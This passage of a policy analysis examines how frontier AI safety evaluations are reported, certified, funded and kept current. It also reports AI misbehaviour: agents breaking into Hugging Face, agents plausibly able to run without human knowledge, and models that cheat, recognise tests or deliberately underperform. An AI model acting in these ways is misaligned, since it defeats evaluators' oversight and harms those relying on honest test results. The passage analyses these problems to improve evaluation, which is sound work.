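*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

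Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied somewhere in the three reports, eight of them fully. No single test satisfied nearly as many. The best test in OpenAI's report was the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a laboratory troubleshooting test, which at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. Anthropic's best test at least partly satisfied 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best 5 of 19.

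The companies often left out different things. All three used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse, so each could have improved its report by adding what a competitor included.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of them: a sample question, full details of elicitation, and what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. They suggest that companies may worry about revealing dangerous information or valuable methods, or about a published question ending up in training data. But a company could redact the name of a pathogen from a sample question, as OpenAI did in an earlier study, and publishing a single question carries much less risk than publishing the whole test.

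The most serious gap is in the description of elicitation, because without those details readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. In July 2026, more than a year after the o3 report, OpenAI's account of the same troubleshooting test still gave little detail about prompts and tools.

When a company doesn't state what would change its conclusion, it can more easily shift its standards after seeing the results. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not what combination of results would raise the model's risk level. Reed and colleagues recommend that companies publish such a combination before testing, as an indication rather than a binding rule, because a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence differently once it has the results.

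Other omissions changed how readers would interpret the scores. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison is inexact because the experts took a harder version of the test, but overall the results are more worrying than they appeared in the original report.

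An accurate description of a test can still leave readers with the wrong impression, as the o3 report did. On a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no improvement. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, which requires a model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

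The sample was only three reports, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, partly because some others had published too little to grade. The results therefore probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was in spring 2025. They may also be out of date, because the team's impression was that reports were becoming more detailed. All three authors had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades or with the criteria.

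### A wider search of published results

Checking model reports by hand takes too long to cover thousands of models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) automates the job with a system that combines public results and documentation into one record. The researchers avoided giving evaluators another form to fill in by hand, because such forms have not been widely adopted. To decide what the record should contain, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

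The record links each score, such as a claimed score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH, to the particular collection, set of questions and scoring rule behind it. The system then flags whether the record has the settings needed to rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

Researchers can see the missing settings by name, and other readers get a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. Reuel and colleagues do not give grades or set a pass mark, and a record with gaps is still accepted. They want to make omissions visible and let readers decide how much each one matters.

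By June 2026 the system covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and 101,843 results, or 101,955 by another count in the same paper. Only some of these results come from safety tests.

The largest gap was in the settings. For each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule, Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings, the maximum length of the model's answers and the temperature, which controls how random those answers are. For tests of AI agents, they also looked for a plan and a statement of limits. At least one of these items was missing in 96.5% of cases, and every agent test lacked both the plan and the limits. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers provided none of the basic settings, while outsiders provided 16.6% of them on average.

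The benchmarks also had little documentation. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for, but this figure probably understates how much is documented. The system found a matching documentation card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably had no card. Some of the missing information, and some of the missing settings, may be in papers that the system did not collect. Reed and colleagues read the model reports themselves, so their evidence on what developers disclose is better, though it covers far fewer models.

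Readers can rarely check one source against another, because only one party reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation reported results on the same measure. In a broader count of all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% differed by that much.

Some of these differences will be due to chance. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and on a 100-question test like the one in ISED's example, a five-point gap between two scores may be due to chance alone. Other differences will come from different prompts or settings. Readers would need details that are usually missing to tell which explanation is right.

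Safety benchmarks did better on one point, since scores reported only by the developer made up 0.8% of their results, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ability benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the figure does not cover the private tests that developers often use for the most dangerous capabilities.

### How flexible a template should be

STREAM and Evaluation Cards handle gaps in reporting in opposite ways. Under STREAM, a report that fails even one criterion is not detailed enough for independent scrutiny. Evaluation Cards include whatever information is available and mark what is missing. STREAM gives developers a clear target, while Evaluation Cards can cover developers that have never heard of the system but put less pressure on them to disclose more.

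Government members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science discussed report templates in San Diego in 2025. They agreed that templates help, that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. They did not settle how flexible a template should be, because the evaluations it would have to cover vary so much.

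STREAM shows why this is difficult. Its three-page template has blanks for details such as the number of questions and the scoring method, which suit a written test but not an uplift study, where researchers compare how well people complete a task with and without an AI model's help. Readers of an uplift study need to know whether the participants resembled likely attackers, how long they had to learn, and whether they made the real pathogen or a harmless substitute. McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM's first version is not sufficient for uplift studies, and let evaluators change the template as they like.

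ISED also wants templates to stay flexible, and warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or hold back innovation. The risk of gaming is smaller for a reporting standard than for a pass mark, because a developer gains little by disclosing a weakness in the approved format. A developer could still fill every field with vague text, which is why STREAM's specific questions are useful. But if a template is so flexible that evaluators can omit any field, they will be tempted to omit the ones that would embarrass the client.

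### Declaring and justifying assumptions

A complete description of a test can still leave out why a low score means the model is safe. STREAM asks for some of this reasoning, but a brief justification is enough for full credit. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, propose making this reasoning central to regulation. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications.

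For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions: the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

The laboratory troubleshooting test, for example, is a good stand-in only if attackers have no easier route that avoids the difficult laboratory steps. If they have one, a model could fail every question and still be dangerous.

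Developers also use today's tests to judge whether the next model will be safe to build. They look for precursors, which are abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this. Three repeat those for existing models, applied to future threats and to precursors. The others are that:

- a dangerous ability cannot appear without its precursor
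- the precursor appears early enough, relative to the computing power used in training, for testers to catch it in time
- the developer tracks everything that makes models more capable, including better data and methods as well as computing power
- forecasts based on all this are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models when the danger is misuse by people. Experts can study what human attackers would try, and testers can have better access than attackers, including to a version of the model without safety training. The assumptions are much harder to justify when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human would think of, or deliberately do badly on the test. In 2024 they saw no clear way to justify assuming that testers had drawn out everything such a model could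 do.

Unlike a reporting standard, the proposal would let regulators halt development if an evaluation revealed unacceptable danger or a developer failed to justify its assumptions adequately. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want development to continue only if reviewers judge the assumptions to hold with very high probability. They believe that several of the assumptions cannot be rigorously justified at present, so a regulator who agreed and applied the rule strictly would have to halt high-risk development immediately. People who want a halt would see this as a strength.

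A regulator who wanted development to continue under supervision would have to accept weaker justifications, and would need a way to decide which were too weak. The proposal's only standard is "very high probability", and two qualified reviewers could easily disagree about whether a developer had met it. They would be giving an opinion on whether the evidence is good enough, as in an assurance engagement, but without the set criteria an accountant has to use.

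## Whether certified standards make results more credible

Most people who rely on a safety evaluation will never repeat it. Supporters of certification think a described procedure gives these people too little reason to believe the result. Their argument has four premises:

1. Readers cannot tell a strong test from a weak one by its description.
2. Developers influence who runs the test, how long it takes, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.
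3. Weak evaluations therefore earn the same trust as strong ones, and they cost less.
4. A certified minimum removes the weakest evaluations, so readers have better grounds to trust the rest.

### What a clean result is worth

The strength of a test matters most when the evaluators find nothing. In an example with invented numbers, 20% of new models have a certain dangerous capability, and any test wrongly flags 5% of the models without it. A weak test catches half of the dangerous models, and a strong one catches 90%.

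In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new models, 200 are dangerous. The weak test misses 100 of them and clears 760 of the 800 harmless ones. Of the 860 models that pass, 100 are dangerous, so a model that passes still has an 11.6% chance of being dangerous. The strong test misses only 20 dangerous models, which lowers that chance to 2.6%.

If p is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f the share of safe models it wrongly flags, the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

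| Share of dangerous models the test catches (invented) | Dangerous models missed, out of 200 | Clean results, out of 1,000 | Chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 860 | 11.6% |
| Half the evaluators catch 50%, half 90% | 60 | 820 | 7.3% |
| 80% | 40 | 800 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 20 | 780 | 2.6% |

A reader who knows that half the evaluators use each test, but not which one a particular evaluator used, should put the chance that a model that passed is dangerous at 7.3%. That figure is too low if the evaluator used the weak test and too high if it used the strong one. If a certifier guaranteed that every test catches at least 80% of dangerous models, the chance would be at most 5%, and the reader would not need to know anything else about the test.

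A certifier would find it hard to guarantee that a test catches a given share of dangerous models. Measuring that share requires a set of models known to have the dangerous capability. If the test caught 16 of 20 such models, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A certifier would more likely check how much time, access and how many attempts the testers had, and infer from these that the test was strong enough.

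### What readers can judge for themselves

Brundage and colleagues argue that openness alone cannot give the public well-founded trust, because many important details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret. Readers often lack even basic information. For example, Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testing without naming the testers, so readers cannot check their track record.

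A fuller description would not solve everything, because evaluators don't always know what they have tested. Brundage and colleagues note that developers may switch to a weaker version of a model when their servers are overloaded, or update the model halfway through an evaluation, without telling anyone. Even an honest evaluator's description of the test would then be wrong.

Readers can judge some aspects of an evaluation quite well themselves. SecureBio disclosed that it had one day less with OpenAI's Astra than agreed, and that it reduced the scope of its work. Readers don't need to know any biology to see the problem, and NPR reported it to a general audience. SecureBio made this disclosure under AEF-1, which suggests that compulsory disclosure could achieve part of what supporters of certification want from a minimum standard.

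The premise that readers cannot judge a test holds for elicitation, but much less for time, access and money. Unfortunately, a certifier would also find elicitation the hardest of these to set a minimum for and check.

### How developers influence evaluations

The evidence that developers influence evaluations is strong. Developers choose the evaluators, and outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release, as Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR.

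AI companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators working inside them, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak.

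Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve whole reports. But readers may need to know a trade secret to judge the risk.

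METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, faced several of these pressures when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI removed non-public information from the report, and its feedback led the investigators to change the structure, emphasis and tone. They said they had lost nothing else that was important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and removed.

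What METR and Redwood admitted is more worrying than the redactions, because no description of the procedure would have revealed it.

Evaluators also need developers' staff to be willing to speak to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

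However, developers sometimes give evaluators substantial access and accept uncomfortable findings. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and some of its own results, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for a public report on the risk that AI agents cause harm inside these companies. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A developer with full control over publication would probably have softened this conclusion.

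### Shopping for a favourable evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. It can also hire several and publish only the most reassuring result. Whether any AI developer has done this is unknown, and confidential contracts would make it hard to spot.

A minimum standard for tests would not stop a developer from commissioning several evaluations and publishing only a clean result. In the invented example, a developer might commission three certified evaluations, each of which catches 80% of dangerous models. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, a dangerous model has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean result. A reader who sees only that result would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 5%, but the true figure is 10.9%, almost as bad as with a single weak test. Evaluators who use similar methods will tend to miss the same dangers, so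 shopping for a clean result would probably help a real developer less than this.

To stop developers from shopping around for an evaluator, a rule would have to make them disclose every evaluation they commission, or let someone else choose the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues favour standard terms of engagement that prevent such shopping around.

### Who pays evaluators and how many there are

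Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator with employee-like access. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

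Nonprofit evaluators have weaker financial ties to developers. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But its staff share a research centre with employees of AI companies, and some have close personal relationships with them. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question its independence.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI does accept free credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind.

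| Evaluator | Main source of money | Other ties to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | Anthropic pays directly | Parent company has other business with Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Some developers cover the cost of an assessment | Needs early access to models |
| METR | Foundations and other donors; a small contract with the European AI Office | Free use of models; personal ties |
| AVERI | Refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives | Free credits from six companies |
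| UK AI Security Institute | The government, £66 million a year | Developers grant access voluntarily |

None of these evaluators is fully independent of developers. Even the government institute needs developers' cooperation, so changing who pays would not be enough to make evaluators fully independent.

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, told NPR that the world has a few dozen evaluation organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI.

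Money is now arriving faster than people. METR announced in August that donors had committed around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

A strict rule on independence would make the shortage worse. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy in systems assurance, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will usually have had some contact with the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor may not own shares in the audited company and other team members must disclose any they hold.

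### Whether weak evaluations drive out strong ones

If readers trust all evaluations equally, a developer has little commercial reason to pay for a better one. Brundage and colleagues warn that responsible developers bear higher costs while less cautious ones can make similar claims more cheaply, a problem economists call adverse selection.

The reasoning is plausible, but it does not measure how much customers or regulators trust different evaluations. Brundage and several of his co-authors also work for organisations that would get more work if governments required audits.

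Some evaluators are already trusted more than others because of their reputations. Donors committed $71 million to METR, which suggests they don't consider all evaluations equally good. OpenAI also brought in METR after the Hugging Face attack, when it most needed outsiders to believe the findings. A certificate would probably help a capable but unknown evaluator more than METR.

Developers also have private reasons to want strong tests. The UK institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed, and a developer that misses such a problem may face a scandal later. But a company would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe, so it will tend to spend less on testing than the public would want, even if nobody is trying to mislead anyone.

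### Whether a minimum removes the weakest evaluations

A minimum standard removes weak evaluations only if developers need the certificate. If certification is voluntary and customers ignore it, a developer can keep publishing uncertified results.

Competing standards would weaken the minimum further. Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that rushing to write standards for AI audits does harm because it produces many inconsistent ones. A developer that could not meet one standard might pick another. The paper proposes a single board to develop and keep updating the standards.

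The shortage of evaluators limits how demanding a compulsory minimum can be. Brundage and colleagues think that third parties could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels of assurance, but could not immediately meet demand from every frontier developer at the highest levels. They also warn that a requirement that creates too much demand could encourage auditors to produce large amounts of poor work. A regulator that starts with a demanding minimum may then have to delay releases or grant exemptions, and exemptions would again allow some of the weakest evaluations.

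### Two scores for the same model

Supporters also expect fixed standards to make results comparable. Another invented example shows what this can and cannot achieve.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of hacking skill when evaluators use the same standard software for every company's models. It scores 95% with software that uses the model developer's own context management features, which control what information from earlier in a long task remains available to the model.

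If one company reported a score from the common set-up and another from its own, a 35-point difference like this one could easily be larger than any real difference between their models. Testing both models with the same fixed set-up avoids this problem.

For a safety decision, however, the higher figure may matter more. An attacker who can use the developer's own features has no reason to use standard software instead. A rule that recognised only the common set-up would make models easier to compare but could badly understate the danger. Evaluators can run both set-ups, fixing the common one in advance and choosing the other to get the best performance. If they explain the difference, readers can understand both scores without certification.

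### Whether silence gives weak evaluators away

One objection to compulsory standards is that good evaluators will disclose their procedures even if not required to, and readers will assume the worst of those that don't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the underlying argument in 1981, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News* respectively.

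Suppose five evaluators have tests that catch 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of dangerous models. If none of them discloses its rate, readers assume each catches the average, 70%. The evaluators at 80% and 90% would look better if they disclosed, so they do. The average among the other three is now 60%, which gives the evaluator at 70% a reason to disclose. The average then drops to 55%, so the evaluator at 60% discloses too. Readers can then infer that the only one left is the evaluator at 50%. Economists call this process unravelling.

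Some evaluators do behave this way. SecureBio publishes its practices, including those that go beyond AEF-1, and METR discloses even its staff's friendships.

But unravelling requires readers to believe what evaluators disclose and to know that silence is a choice. Neither condition holds well here. No evaluator can prove that its test catches 80% of dangerous models, and most evaluators probably could not estimate the share their test catches. Evaluators also often have innocent reasons for silence, such as withholding biological details that would help an attacker. Some contracts bar them from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters, so the developer may have chosen the silence. The gaps in model reports suggest that unravelling has not gone very far. Even the three relatively open companies that Reed and colleagues studied in 2025 left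 out details that their competitors disclosed.

Unravelling is more likely for facts that outsiders can check, such as the number of days and the source of payment. A voluntary certificate could extend it to facts they cannot check, because an evaluator could prove its quality to a certifier without publishing its methods. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation. Its record shows that companies will pay for certification if customers avoid products without it. It is not yet clear that customers would avoid uncertified AI products.

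### When a certificate misleads

A certificate can also make readers trust a clean result too much. Suppose readers believe every certified test catches 80% of dangerous models, but one catches only half. When a model passes that test, they will put the chance that it is dangerous at 5%, when it is actually 11.6%. Without the certificate, they might have been more careful.

Manheim and colleagues fear that audits will turn into "safety washing", where a company follows the procedures only to look safe. Readers can also expect too much from an honest audit. The public tends to think that a financial audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to avoid the same misunderstanding by stating how much assurance they give.

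More seriously, certified tests could all become weaker at once. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, evaluators who use similar methods may all miss the danger, however carefully they follow the standard.

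Uncertified tests have the same weakness, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence available. But a certificate gives people more confidence in a test, so a certified test does more damage when it fails. Certifiers can reduce this risk by certifying something narrower, such as that the evaluator was independent and had 20 days with the final model. That is less impressive than certifying that the test was strong, but much easier to get right.

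### When the minimum becomes the most anyone does

Evaluators who already do more than the minimum may cut back once they can earn the same certificate with a cheaper test. In the invented example of 1,000 models, suppose a minimum of 80% leads everyone to run a test that catches exactly 80% of dangerous models. Evaluators would then miss 40 of the 200 dangerous models.

If half the evaluations had previously caught 50% and half 90%, they would have missed 60 in total, so the minimum reduces the number missed. If nine in ten had already used the stronger, 90% test, they would have missed only 28, so the minimum increases the number missed. It makes no difference to the total when three-quarters of evaluations already use the stronger test. The real share is probably well below that, because most outside evaluators get little time and access, though nobody has measured it.

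SecureBio and METR show that some evaluators will voluntarily exceed a minimum. But both are nonprofits that chose their own rules, so their example is weak evidence of what a firm competing on price would do. A certificate with several levels, like the four that Brundage and colleagues propose, would at least let readers see who had done more.

### Certifiers who depend on those they certify

If developers choose and pay the certifier, certification may just move the conflict of interest from the evaluator to the certifier. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives this as a warning to AI evaluators, and adds that studies of financial auditing show such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. Freedman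 told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff".

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to rotate off a company after a set period, and could report interference through a protected channel. Anthropic itself says evaluation money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

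A common fund would address the problems of companies paying their own assessors and shopping for lenient ones. But whoever runs the fund would have to decide which assessors qualify and which methods to approve, so the fund would need its own minimum standard and protection from the companies that finance it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having insurers pay, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, but note that there is little evidence on how well any of these alternatives work.

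A fund cannot give evaluators access to a model either. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who need access to future models may feel pressure to soften their findings. An assessor paid by the fund would face the same pressure, as would a certifier that has to inspect models or interview staff. Unless the developer has a duty to give them access, it can still restrict access for those who publish unfavorable findings.

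## Whether fixed standards can keep up with AI models

Critics of fixed standards doubt that a certificate would stay meaningful for long. Evaluators are still learning which methods work, and developers release new models faster than standards bodies can revise a document. A prompt that brings out one model's abilities may work poorly on another. Once developers know exactly how a regulator will test a model, they can also improve the result without making the model safer. If the critics are right, a standard that fixed methods in 2026 would soon require evaluators to run bad tests, even when they knew of better ones.

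This argument applies mainly to rules about how to run a test and what counts as passing. A rule about who may pay the evaluator does not go out of date when a new model comes out.

### How much evaluators agree on

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NIST asked readers which practices in the guide were established and which were emerging. Researchers at Princeton University replied that evaluators should aim to measure reliability as well as accuracy.

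The statistical methods used in evaluations are changing too. In another report, AI 800-3, NIST used data from 22 leading AI models on three common benchmarks to test generalised linear mixed models, which can account for some questions being harder than others. In many cases these estimated the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques. A rule requiring the usual way of calculating error bars would often have held evaluators to a less precise method.

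Test conditions can matter even when nobody thinks of them as part of the method. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant, the model behind ChatGPT for people who had not logged in. They used both the ChatGPT website and the API, which lets other software use the model. On each, they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off.

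With search off, the model was less accurate on the website than through the API. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one benchmark it reversed which channel scored higher. For up to 21% of questions, the model did not give the same answer all three times.

Most benchmarks use the API and ask each question once, so a standard based on common practice would have required testing under conditions that differ from how most people use the model. However, scores on the website and the API differed by only 2 to 3 points, and the questions did not test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Supporters of standards can also cite the results, because two evaluators who each chose their own conditions could not have compared their scores.

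Choosing which dangers to test for is difficult too. In comments on NIST's plans for a testing standard, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) compared general-purpose models with a system that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The X-ray system takes one kind of input and has well-understood abilities and risks, whereas a general-purpose model accepts almost any input, so its abilities and risks are much harder to specify in advance. The Forum is an industry body and may prefer loose rules, but it still wanted separate guidance for general-purpose models and their inclusion in international standards.

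Evaluators agree on some practices. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science said that one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is tuning a model's set-up on the questions used for the final score. It also advised evaluators to report uncertainty, keep full logs and record the model version. A regulator could require all of this now with little risk of regretting it. The immaturity of the science is a much better reason to avoid fixing how evaluators search for a model's best performance than to avoid requiring these practices.

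### How quickly tests go out of date

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had yet solved. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning scores are now too high to separate the best models.

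The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath with 43 problems in Tier 4, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections probably explain only part of the rise, but some of the earlier scores reflected errors in the test as well as the models' ability.

Coding tests have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and a model passes a problem if its solution passes a set of automatic checks. The benchmark is called "Verified" because software developers reviewed it in 2024, in an effort organised by OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

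OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, it found that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Standards take a long time to write by comparison. NIST announced its project to draft AI standards in March 2025 and published an outline of the testing standard that July, the same month that Epoch launched Tier 4. In August 2026 NIST still listed the testing standard as an outline. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated about a month later.

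Under the plan in NIST's *Outline* (2025), the joint committee of ISO and IEC would still have to take up the finished draft and reach consensus on the text.

NIST's other draft in the same project came out first, with comments due by 16 September 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. It contains templates for documenting datasets and models for the public. Its earlier release fits the idea that people can agree more easily on what to disclose than on how to test, though two documents are a very small sample.

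### What faulty maths and coding tests mean for safety

FrontierMath and SWE-bench measure useful abilities that developers work hard to improve. Developers do not normally try to make their models better at helping with weapons, so tests of dangerous abilities may take longer to saturate. But safety tests can saturate too, as OpenAI's doubts about two of its biology tests suggest.

Relying on a saturated test of a dangerous ability still errs on the side of caution. If every new model gets nearly full marks on a virology test, a regulator can require safeguards for all of them, but cannot use the test to tell a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

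Faulty scoring is worse, because a test that rejects correct answers makes a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a 100-question test, and a model can correctly answer 70% of the questions. If the scorer rejects every answer to 16 of the questions, roughly the share with faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified, the model will score about 59% and the regulator won't require the extra safeguards.

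OpenAI bases some thresholds on the scores of experts who took the same test. This offers some protection against faulty questions, since they would lower the experts' scores too. A threshold written into a rule without such a comparison would lack this protection.

A high score on a test of safeguards means that the model refused harmful requests or that a filter blocked them, so the same faults can mislead readers in a different direction.

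| Fault | Test of a dangerous ability | Test of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Every new model gets nearly full marks | All models look dangerous, and the most dangerous do not stand out | All models look safe, even if new attacks would work |
| The scorer makes mistakes | Rejecting correct answers makes a model look safer | Overlooking harmful answers makes a model look safer |
| Questions leak into training data | The model may look more dangerous than it is | The model may have learned to refuse only those questions, and looks safer than it is |
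| The model recognises the test and acts cautiously | The model looks safer than it is | The model looks safer than it is |

The audits of coding and maths tests show that experts can write and check a test and still leave serious mistakes in it. Developers' private safety tests could easily have similar mistakes, which outsiders are less likely to find. The audits do not show how many safety tests are faulty.

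### Different prompts for different models

Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, since a model may do badly only because the prompt does not suit it. In the Network's view, evaluators should always score models by the same criteria, with the same graders, but how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. To find out what a model can do, they need to look for the conditions that suit it.

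Safety evaluators often want to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model. The Network's reasoning implies that, for this purpose, they should adapt their prompts to each model but keep the scoring the same. This supports the critics on prompting and their opponents on scoring, although METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that results can still depend heavily on which scoring rule everyone uses.

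Computing budgets raise the same problem. According to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), an example in the AI 800-2 draft limits an AI agent to 500,000 weighted tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). The limit makes products easier to compare, but an attacker does not have to respect it. The Network refers evaluators to research by the UK AI Security Institute in which larger budgets led to higher success rates on hacking tasks.

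The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The 92% figure is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying and can recognise success, while the 5% figure is more relevant for one who would be caught after the first failure.

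A minimum standard can allow for much of the change in AI models. It could require at least 50 attempts and let evaluators make more. The right number would change over time, but a regulator can raise it more easily than it can rewrite a method. A regulator would have more difficulty specifying how to find a good prompt for a model that does not exist yet.

### Goodhart's law and known tests

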